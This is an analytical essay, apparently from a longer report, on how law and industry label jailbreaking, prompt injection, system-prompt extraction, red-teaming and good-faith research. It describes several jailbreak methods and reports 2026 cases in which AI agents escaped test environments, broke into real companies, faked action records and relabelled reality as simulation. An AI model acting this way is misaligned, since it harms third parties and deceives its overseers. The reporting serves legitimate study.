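The evidence for the first premise is good. Anthropic's pirated library is the clearest example, because the authors had never put those books online. Ziff Davis's unproven allegations about GPTBot also support it. Masnick and SerpApi's lawyers both make the argument against Google, whose whole business began with scraping the web, and the lawyers add that neither Google nor SerpApi circumvents anything when it scrapes. The premise needs qualifying because AI companies now license some of their data and most site owners want search engines to visit.

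The second premise is also true of the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI described, if their accounts are right. The distillers compare favorably in one respect, because they mostly bought their answers, directly or through resellers, while the operators of the crawlers that burdened Wikimedia and SourceHut paid nothing and left the sites' owners to cover the costs.

The conclusion follows only if training without permission is what makes something an attack. The companies have three replies, all based on some wrong other than training without permission.

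One difference is that websites publish their pages to everyone, whereas Claude's answers are available only to customers who accept a contract. This difference matters legally, and it helped hiQ and Bright Data in court. But many websites have terms as well. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for breaking its terms, alleging that Anthropic's bots returned more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. The difference also doesn't justify using the pirated books. And since almost anyone can buy an account, a chatbot's answers are not much more private than a website.

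The companies' better reply is that distillers lied about who they were, but crawlers have also used disguises. In May 2025 Wikipedia noticed a surge of apparently human visitors, mostly from Brazil, and had to change its bot detection. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, Perplexity sent others that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser and switched IP addresses. Cloudflare had set up new websites that barred all crawlers, and Perplexity could still describe their contents. Perplexity disputed the findings and said that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it.

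This evidence weakens any claim that AI companies as a group behave more openly than distillers, but it doesn't show that the three main accusers scraped deceptively. In Cloudflare's tests, OpenAI's crawler read robots.txt and stopped. The closest allegation against OpenAI is that it ignored robots.txt while crawling under its own name, which is rude but not deceptive. So the accusers can still object to distillers' false accounts without contradicting themselves, at least on what is publicly known.

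Their other reply is that distillation may be a safety risk. Unlike copying a recipe site, it might give someone a model that can find software flaws but lacks the teacher's safeguards. If so, governments have a reason to care about distillation even if the accusers are hypocrites. But the danger would be the same if the teacher's owner had agreed to the distillation, so safety can't explain why permission should decide which distillation counts as an attack.

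The charge is therefore strongest against definitions that rest on permission alone, such as the one Google's analysts used in February 2026. Google first let websites opt out of AI training in September 2023, after it had released its Bard chatbot. Under that definition, publishers could make the same complaint about whatever Google had trained on before then.

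## Jailbreaking and prompt injection

"Jailbreaking" originally meant removing Apple's restrictions from an iPhone so that its owner could install programs Apple hadn't approved. People who did this risked violating Section 1201, the law that Google and Reddit used against SerpApi. The Librarian of Congress, who grants exemptions every three years on the advice of the Copyright Office, exempted the practice in July 2010. Apple had opposed the exemption, but the Copyright Office concluded that altering a phone's software to let it run other programs is fair use.

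People began using the word for chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within days, users were sharing prompts that got it to answer questions it normally refused, often by asking it to play a character without rules. Calling this jailbreaking likens the user to someone removing a company's restrictions from their own phone. The comparison works for an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer, but not for ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's computers.

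### Who writes the text and who could be harmed

Willison (2022) coined the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on September 12, 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. He had seen examples that Riley Goodside posted the day before. Goodside asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a joke phrase instead, and the model did so. The name alludes to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a box meant for something like a surname. In both cases, the software fails to separate instructions from the material it is supposed to process.

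*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) describes the safeguards that a request to a chatbot usually passes through. A filter checks the request, and the service adds hidden instructions called a system prompt. The model then writes an answer, and another filter checks it. Jailbreaking aims to get a forbidden answer past these safeguards, while system prompt extraction aims to make the model reveal its hidden instructions.

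| Practice | Who writes the text | Person deceived | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | The user | None | Other people, if the answer helps the user hurt them |
| Prompt injection through a web page or email | An outsider | The user, who doesn't know the text is there | The user, if the model can reach their files or accounts |
| Extraction of hidden instructions | The user | None | The service's operator, if the instructions are valuable and secret |

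Albert and colleagues, like OWASP, count jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. They call a user's own attempt "direct" and text planted by an outsider "indirect". The broad usage makes some technical sense, because both exploit a model's inability to reliably tell which instructions to follow. But it gives the same name to a user trying to talk a chatbot out of its rules from their own account and an attacker planting instructions in a stranger's inbox.

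### "Paid someone to hack"

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement and submitted examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI's February 2024 motion to dismiss parts of the suit, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), alleged that the Times "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI said this person needed tens of thousands of attempts and used deceptive prompts to exploit a bug that the company had promised to address.

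The Times replied that it had prompted the model with the opening words or sentences of its own articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). The Times objected that OpenAI was treating the detection of copying as wrongdoing.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument about the evidence. If getting an article out of ChatGPT takes thousands of attempts, few people will do so to avoid paying for a subscription, which matters for fair use. But the number of attempts doesn't make the Times's prompting hacking, and the Times was looking for its own text, so it exposed nobody else's secrets.

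OpenAI made the accusation as an argument in its motion, not as a claim against the Times under computer-crime law. OPB's *'The New York Times' takes OpenAI to court* (2025) reports that a judge heard the motion in January 2025, after the court had merged the case with two other publishers' suits. In April 2025 Judge Stein, who later ruled on Ziff Davis's robots.txt claim, allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. The publishers then argued that they needed a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, partly to answer the charge that they had manufactured their evidence, and the court ordered OpenAI to hand over the conversations without identifying details.

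### Hidden instructions as trade secrets

OpenEvidence runs a chatbot that answers medical questions, mainly for doctors. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, for trade-secret theft, breach of contract and violations of the CFAA and other laws. The complaint accused Pathway of using stolen credentials and "dozens" of prompt injection attacks. Under the narrower definition, these attacks were extraction, because Pathway's side allegedly typed the prompts itself to get OpenEvidence's system prompt. Pathway also allegedly impersonated a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get around a ban on non-medical use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025).

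OpenEvidence's lawyer called prompt injection one of the "most dangerous forms of cyberattack" against AI systems, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*. Pathway called it lawful reverse engineering through a public interface, JD Supra reports. Pathway also accused OpenEvidence of opening accounts on Pathway's service under false pretenses to compare the two products.

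The trade-secret claim raises the question of whether instructions can be secret if the model will recite them to a customer who asks in the right way. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, compare them to software source code, which can remain a trade secret after a company has sold millions of copies of the program. Source code stays secret because it is hard to recover from the finished program, so the answer may depend on how hard the instructions are to extract. Instructions that a model reveals after one simple question are hard to call secret, but OpenEvidence could argue that the need for dozens of prompts showed it had protected its instructions.

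Companies also disagree about whether system prompts need protection. Anthropic doesn't consider revealing a system prompt a cybersecurity risk, doesn't try to prevent it and publishes its own. This counts against treating every extracted system prompt as stolen property, but it doesn't settle OpenEvidence's claim, because a specialized company's instructions may contain more of what makes its product valuable.

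The alleged impersonation is easier to judge because, like distillers' false accounts, it could count as an improper way to get a secret. If Pathway had asked only ordinary medical questions, the impersonation would have been just as dishonest but would not have revealed a secret.

The Pathway case ended without a ruling on these questions. OpenEvidence dropped it in October 2025, after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to pursue its allegations in the Doximity suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It also agreed to settle a similar suit against Veracity Health. In November, two rivals accused OpenEvidence of using the courts for a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025).

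### Stolen keys and bypassed safeguards

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten people in a federal court in Virginia over a scheme to misuse its Azure OpenAI service. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft accused them of using stolen credentials and custom software to generate harmful content. Its claims included violations of the CFAA and the federal racketeering law. In February 2025 Microsoft named four developers, based in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group found customers' credentials exposed in public sources and used them to access the customers' accounts. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* alleges that the generated content included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

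The stolen credentials would support a computer-crime claim even if the defendants had generated only harmless images. If they had used their own paid accounts, Microsoft could still have complained that they broke its terms, and the celebrities would still have been harmed, but the CFAA claim would have been much weaker. The case is therefore good evidence that the law covers breaking into accounts, but not that it covers jailbreaking.

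### Is talking a model out of its rules unauthorized access?

Albert and colleagues consider what would happen if a company used the CFAA against someone who only typed prompts. Someone with no right to use the service would probably be liable, even with good motives. The outcome is less clear for someone with a valid account. Since *Van Buren*, liability depends on whether they reached an area of the computer that was closed to them, and nobody has established what the "areas" of a language model are.

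On one reading of *Van Buren*, unauthorized access requires entering a closed area of the computer. Someone who types into a box they are allowed to use hasn't done that, whatever the model writes back. Albert and colleagues compare this to a thief who tricks someone behind a closed door into revealing a secret, which may be wrong but isn't breaking in.

Other passages in the same decision refer to obtaining information located in "off limits" areas, without requiring the person to enter those areas. On this reading, getting a model to reveal its system prompt or private training data could be a violation. Albert and colleagues conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive.

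The broader reading has the strange result that the Times could have violated a computer-crime law by getting ChatGPT to recite the Times's own articles, because OpenAI didn't want ChatGPT to reproduce news articles. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) favors the narrower reading. It argues that when a user gets a refused answer by recasting the request as a classroom exercise, calling this hacking is "a stretch" because the user has only asked a question that the model will answer. The argument is persuasive, except perhaps when a user extracts stored text that the company keeps from every customer.

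The CFAA also punishes anyone who knowingly sends a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer. This provision doesn't depend on which areas of the computer the person may access. Courts generally don't consider the disclosure of information to be damage, so a successful jailbreak alone wouldn't qualify, but a prompt that took the service offline for other users might. In *Pulte Homes*, a federal appeals court found that a union had caused damage with calls and emails that overwhelmed a company's systems.

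Planted text reaches a model when an unsuspecting user has the model read it, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the user was merely a conduit for the person who planted it. Albert and colleagues call this a novel theory that courts might not accept. That is unfortunate, because planted text is the practice most likely to hurt someone who has done nothing wrong.

A defendant could also raise the First Amendment, since a prompt is usually plain English. The closest precedent is *MBTA v. Anderson*, in which the Boston transit authority tried to use the damage provision against MIT students who planned a talk on riding the subway for free. The judge suggested at a 2008 hearing that the authority had read the law too broadly, but the case settled. A court could instead compare a prompt to computer code, which gets less protection because of what it makes machines do.

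### Three words and an export control

In June 2026 the US government acted on an alleged jailbreak without needing a court to decide whether it was one. The directive that led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) describes their method, based on an account by Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had asked to review the report. Fable refused when the researchers asked it to review code with known vulnerabilities for security issues, but it wrote patches when they asked it to "fix this code". They then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. An attacker might use the same request to locate flaws, since a model has to find a flaw to fix it.

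David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called this a jailbreak and wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Anthropic called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Moussouris argued that it was not a bypass, because repairing code is what defenders most need from these models. About 100 security professionals argued in an open letter that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi, could do the same kind of review.

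Accounts also differ on how the government handled it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports an official's claim that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government gave the company 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The fix was a filter aimed at the technique Amazon had reported, and the Commerce Department's AI testing center reviewed the safeguards first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would only make the model less useful to defenders. She seems to have been right about the loss of usefulness, since The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after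 a two-week government ban* reports that the new filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

The mere existence of a jailbreak was a poor reason to single out Fable. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable at launch, compared with 91 on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall writes for 0DIN, which runs a bounty program for AI flaws and so benefits from attention to jailbreaks. The government's better argument was that one jailbreak of a very capable model could be worse than 100 of a weak one.

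After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating combines how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0 regardless of the other factors.

Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before other tools could would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 now, because every scanner detects the flaw. "Fix this code" was extremely easy to discover, but by this standard it would rate 0 if it exposed only flaws that other models could find just as well, and higher if it worked on flaws that only Fable could find. Anthropic had an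 interest in this standard, having argued that the jailbreak wasn't serious. The standard is still sensible, because it focuses on what an attacker gains rather than on whether a model answered something it was supposed to refuse.

### Jailbreaks for pay

AI companies also pay people to jailbreak their models. The largest rewards are usually for a universal jailbreak, one technique that works on a whole set of forbidden questions.

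| Program | What earns the top reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with HackerOne, 2025 | A verified universal jailbreak of filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, 2025 | One prompt that gets answers to ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, from April 2026 | One prompt that gets answers to five biology questions | $25,000, later $50,000 |
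| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, from July 2026 | A universal jailbreak of the company's biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* gave participants early access to the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions using several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI turned its temporary competitions into a permanent private program and doubled the top reward (OpenAI, 2026).

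Bounty applicants give OpenAI their name, affiliation and experience, and the company chooses whom to admit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires a nondisclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid bypassing its safety measures, so anyone else could lose their account for a prompt that earns an admitted tester $50,000.

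The agreements also make it hard for outsiders to judge the results. Anthropic was more open about a public challenge in February 2025, when 339 people tried to get past its filters. Four passed all eight levels, and the company paid $55,000. This showed that the filters could fail but that defeating them took considerable effort. If a company keeps its bounty results private, outsiders can't tell whether a higher reward reflects stronger safeguards or greater concern about the danger.

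### What separates the paid from the punished

Companies pay only people who accept their conditions, but consent doesn't explain whom they sue. Users have openly shared jailbreaks without permission since 2022. Microsoft and OpenEvidence both sued over more than prompts, alleging that the defendants had used other people's credentials or identities.

Purpose is a less reliable guide. Bounty hunters may want money, the Times wanted evidence, and OpenEvidence, if Pathway is right, wanted to compare products. A bad purpose matters more when it leads to harm, as with the images Microsoft described, which injured the people in them whether or not anyone had consented to the use of the software.

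Companies treat disclosure very differently from users of the old Bugtraq mailing list, who published flaws to pressure vendors. OpenAI pays researchers to report flaws privately and requires them to keep their findings confidential. The New York Times put its results in a public court filing, and OpenAI accused it of hacking. Reporting a jailbreak privately gives a company a chance to fix it, but publication may be the only way to prove that the company has ignored it.

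The hardest person to classify is someone the company never invited who uses their own account, hurts nobody and reports what they find. This person does what the bounty programs pay for, but without the company's consent.

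## Red-teaming: who counts as a legitimate tester

The idea of a red team included permission long before AI, so the term is a poor fit for someone who tests a system uninvited.

### From war games to chatbots

During the Cold War, American military planners ran war games in which a red team played the Soviet side, to show commanders how an enemy might defeat their plans. Computer security specialists borrowed the idea. In June 1997, in an exercise called Eligible Receiver, a red team from the National Security Agency broke into US military networks with software that anyone could download. Most of the networks' defenders didn't know it was a test, but their superiors had ordered it. A US government glossary of security terms defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized" to imitate an adversary.

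It isn't always clear who can give that authorization. In September 2019, two employees of the security company Coalfire entered an Iowa county courthouse after midnight as part of a security test for the state's court system, which had hired them. The sheriff arrested them, and prosecutors charged them with burglary even though they carried a letter authorizing the test. County officials argued that the state couldn't authorize a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2020.

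When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew about red-teaming unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). In August 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. More than 2,200 people took 50-minute turns at laptops, trying to make eight companies' language models misbehave. One student got a model to reveal a credit card number by telling it that the number was the student's name.

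The participants had permission, since the companies had agreed to all of this. But they had little else in common with the NSA's team, a small group of specialists attacking a whole organization.

### What the official definitions require

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers". It also required companies building the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

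NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI has a similar description but more detail about the testers. They can be members of the public, experts in a subject such as medicine, a mixture of the two, or people working alongside an AI system. The EU AI Act mostly uses the term "adversarial testing". Companies whose general-purpose models pose what the act calls systemic risk must carry out and document this testing, using their own staff or outsiders. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, generally expects companies to also bring in qualified independent evaluators. Companies can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for evaluators and can't find any.

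| Document | Who tests | Role of the system's owner |
|---|---|---|
| US security glossary | An organized group | Must authorize the test |
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Usually a dedicated red team | Often collaborates |
| NIST guidance, 2024 | The public, experts or both, sometimes with AI | Often collaborates |
| EU AI Act | Company staff or outsiders | Must arrange the test |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | Chooses the evaluators |

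All of the AI definitions describe tests that the developer arranges or joins, though none excludes uninvited tests. The two European documents place the duty to test on the developer, and an outsider's independent findings help a company meet that duty only if the company chooses to use them.

### Too vague to certify anything

Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed recent exercises and the research literature and found that people disagreed about what the term meant and what role it could play in regulation. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", measures that look protective but do little.

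Suppose one company pays ten biologists to question a model for two months, and another invites fifty volunteers to do the same for an afternoon. Both can truthfully announce that they red-teamed their models. A regulator can't tell from that claim what the testers looked for or what would have counted as a failure.

A red team can also fail by chance. If Anthropic had picked only 20 people at random from the 339 in its February 2025 challenge, there would have been a 78 percent chance of missing all four who succeeded. Anthropic could then have reported that a red team had found no way through.

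Feffer and Sinha offered a bank of questions to guide future exercises. Practitioners have since tried to make the work more systematic. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's products, distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking, which scores a model on a fixed set of questions. Microsoft's testers imitate real attacks on a whole product, not only the model inside it. They also record the kind of person they are imitating, who may be an ordinary user with no bad intentions. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* still finds most of the field too focused on technical flaws in models.

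These proposals make red-teaming exercises easier to compare, but they don't set a passing standard. The label "red-teamed" still describes effort, and readers need the details of an exercise to know how much went into it.

### The ranks of tester

AI companies sort testers by how much they trust them. Their own staff can use unreleased models with the safeguards switched off. Contractors work under confidentiality agreements. One is Irregular, a security company that builds test environments for Anthropic and Meta. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test models by agreement with the developers, sometimes before release.

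Independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, are less independent than the term suggests because the company decides what they see. That access can be broad. For a 2026 investigation of its own models, Anthropic gave METR access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, whom it allowed to share confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks with an option to extend it. OpenAI also brought in METR and the research group Redwood Research to investigate an incident that summer. Senator Josh Hawley later complained that the outside auditors had "limited visibility" into it, according to CyberScoop.

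Bounty hunters rank next, and uninvited outsiders rank last. Since early 2026, companies have also been adding a rank between the evaluators and the general public.

### Access for vetted professionals

A filter that blocks requests to find software flaws also blocks the people who repair them. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program addresses this by checking the person as well as the prompt. It started as a pilot with $10 million in API credits for defensive work. Individuals could verify their identity online, while companies applied through an OpenAI representative. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, approved uses included security education and responsible vulnerability research. OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model, to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

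The program has since become part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products. Applicants choose between levels called Blue and Red, and OpenAI considers their organization's needs and eligibility. They must give extra identification and describe their professional use, according to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*. The main condition is that the work be defensive and concern systems or data that the applicant owns, operates or has explicit authorization to test.

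This would have admitted some of the hackers who wrote for Bugtraq and excluded others. Jeremy Allison could probably have used such a program to develop pwdump, because he could run Windows NT on his own machine, but someone probing Microsoft's live servers without an invitation could not have. A test based on an organization's needs also favors people with an employer, and many early hackers had no employer willing to vouch for them.

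The best-documented complaint came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. In July 2026 it was investigating how an intruder had got into its servers. Its staff submitted the intruder's commands to leading commercial models for analysis, but the providers' filters blocked the requests. The staff then switched to Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, which they ran themselves.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommends that, before an emergency, defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves, though it says explicitly that it isn't arguing against safeguards. Hugging Face would easily have met OpenAI's main condition, since it was examining an attack on its own systems. But vetting only helps defenders who have already completed it, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the program after the incident.

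### One prompt, seven senders

Suppose seven people each ask the same model to find a flaw in the same program that lets an outsider take control of the server it runs on, and to write code that proves the flaw exists. The table shows what each person could reasonably expect.

| Sender | Likely response | Likely name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Company employee | Full answer from a model without filters | Capability evaluation |
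| Contractor | Full answer inside a test environment | Evaluation exercise |
| Government institute | Full answer, by agreement with the company | Safety testing |
| Independent evaluator | Whatever the agreement allows | Third-party assessment |
| Vetted professional | Fewer refusals than ordinary customers get | Authorized security work |
| Bounty hunter | A refusal, with a reward for getting past it if the bounty covers the topic | Bounty submission |
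| Uninvited outsider | A refusal, and perhaps a closed account after repeated attempts | Jailbreaking |

Even if the code in every row were identical and equally dangerous if leaked, the company would have a good reason to treat the senders differently. It knows who most of them are and can hold them to an agreement, but it may know only the last one's email address.

But you can't tell who owns the server from the sender's rank. Even if an AI company permits someone to use its model, only the server's owner can permit a break-in. This doesn't matter in most tests because the target is fictional, but in 2026 several tests reached real ones.

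### When the tests reached real companies

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can find and exploit software flaws, on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks. The test environment could reach the outside world only through a program for installing software packages. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to get onto the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and broke into its servers to get them.

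Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, according to a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The only customer content the agents reached was five data sets that seemed to be connected with security benchmarks. According to a letter from Representative Casar's office, based on the later investigations, about 700 agents took part and some faked records of their actions. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but the tests continued.

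OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a machine to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but the environment Irregular built was connected to the internet.

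In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the real one. It kept going after recognizing that the company was real. In another case, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The third case, involving Claude Mythos 5, shows how much can depend on a label. Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where programmers get Python software. It reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then classified its surroundings as a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems.

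Meta confirmed a similar break-in by its Muse Spark model in August. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions on live systems.

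### What everyone called it

The OpenAI case comes close to a controlled experiment in naming, because Hugging Face described the break-in before it knew who was behind it. On July 16 it wrote of an "intrusion" and an "attacker", and said it had reported the matter to law enforcement. On July 21 OpenAI came forward as the party responsible and called the same events a "security incident during model evaluation". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* compares the two accounts.

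Learning the source changed Hugging Face's judgment of the people involved more than its description of what happened. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, The Record reports. But the company's later timeline still counts "attacker actions" and calls the episode a campaign to steal test solutions.

The companies' wording also became harsher as they learned more. OpenAI's technical report states that its models "performed computer network exploitation". In July, Anthropic considered its cases closer to a "harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test) than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behavior matches their developers' intentions. By September, it had found a fourth case and judged the models' actions "misaligned". It had re-run Mythos 5 from points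 in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

Journalists preferred stronger words from the start. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* called the OpenAI case a "cyberattack". Moon (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, covered the British tests. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) is wrong to use "escaped", since Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open. The word fits OpenAI's models, which broke through a barrier.

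Officials differed in how they described the incident. Two members of the House Homeland Security Committee asked for a briefing on a "serious AI security incident", a phrase close to OpenAI's own. State attorneys general were much blunter. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) described a "multi-day hacking intrusion" in a letter from several states, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena over "the hacking of Hugging Face".

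| Speaker | Case | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 16 | OpenAI | "Intrusion", "attacker" |
| OpenAI, July 21 | OpenAI | "Security incident", "unprecedented cyber incident" |
| Anthropic, July 30 | Anthropic | "Harness and operational failure" |
| Anthropic, September | Anthropic | "Misaligned", "recklessness" |
| Meta, August | Meta | "Misconfiguration" |
| NPR, July | OpenAI | "Gone rogue", "cyberattack" |
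| Iowa's attorney general, August | OpenAI | "Multi-day hacking intrusion" |
| California's attorney general, November | OpenAI | "Cyberattacks on third parties" |

"Incident" and "misconfiguration" describe an event without saying who did it, but Meta's statement, quoted by Gold in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, names the contractor. Senators rejected the excuse in a letter to the company, published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), that called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high."

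An innocent explanation for the mild wording is that security teams commonly write blame-free reports so that staff will be frank about mistakes. Anthropic said it was following this custom, and it freely used the word "attack" for what Claude did. But the companies don't extend the custom to outsiders. That same month, OpenAI used the word "campaign" for the distillers who extracted its models' hidden reasoning, but not for the days its own agents spent inside another company's production systems.

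### Would an outsider get the same words?

At a Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the OpenAI case. He said they would then read like an indictment with a confession attached. Johnson (2026) quotes Ohm in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* and agrees that a person who did the same things would almost certainly face charges under the CFAA. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also thinks the CFAA would ordinarily prohibit such conduct by a human.

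But the substitution changes an important fact, because an employee who breaks into a server means to do it. The CFAA generally requires intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, replied that this excuse gets weaker with each case, since companies now know what their models can do. That is a good argument for calling a repeat reckless, but it is less clear that knowing something might happen amounts to intending it.

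Schneier compares the OpenAI incident to the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released an experimental program that spread to thousands of computers, and a jury later convicted him under the CFAA. Morris didn't want to cause the damage, but he designed his program to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI designed its test to keep the models in. Schneier's other comparison is harder to answer. He writes that if the model had come from a Chinese company, "This would be an international crisis."

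The fairest comparison is with a graduate student who runs the same benchmark on a rented server and whose agent escapes in the same way. Hugging Face would have first responded with the same words and the same call to law enforcement, since it didn't know the source. After that, the student would be much worse off. OpenAI could bring in the security company CrowdStrike, help Hugging Face investigate and offer it access to better models. Within a week of the first disclosure, it could announce that the two companies were now partners in dealing with the problem. The student could deny malicious intent just as truthfully, but would probably be answering investigators' questions.

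In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for endangering and misleading the public, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI objected that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance" and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. These remedies address how OpenAI runs its business, and Bonta could seek them without proving that anyone there was a hacker.

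## Good faith: the legal risk of independent testing

The graduate student whose agent escaped a test could truthfully say that nobody meant any harm. In May 2022, the Justice Department issued a written policy on such claims, telling federal prosecutors not to charge anyone under the CFAA for good-faith security research.

### What prosecutors mean by good faith

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* sets three conditions:

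- The researcher accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw.
- The researcher works in a way designed to avoid harming anyone.
- The researcher uses the findings mainly to make that kind of device or online service safer, or to protect its users.

Someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner can't qualify as a good-faith researcher by calling it research. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) explains that the evidence must show both that the conduct was good-faith research and that the defendant intended it to be. A plan written before the test and a prompt report to the company would help show both.

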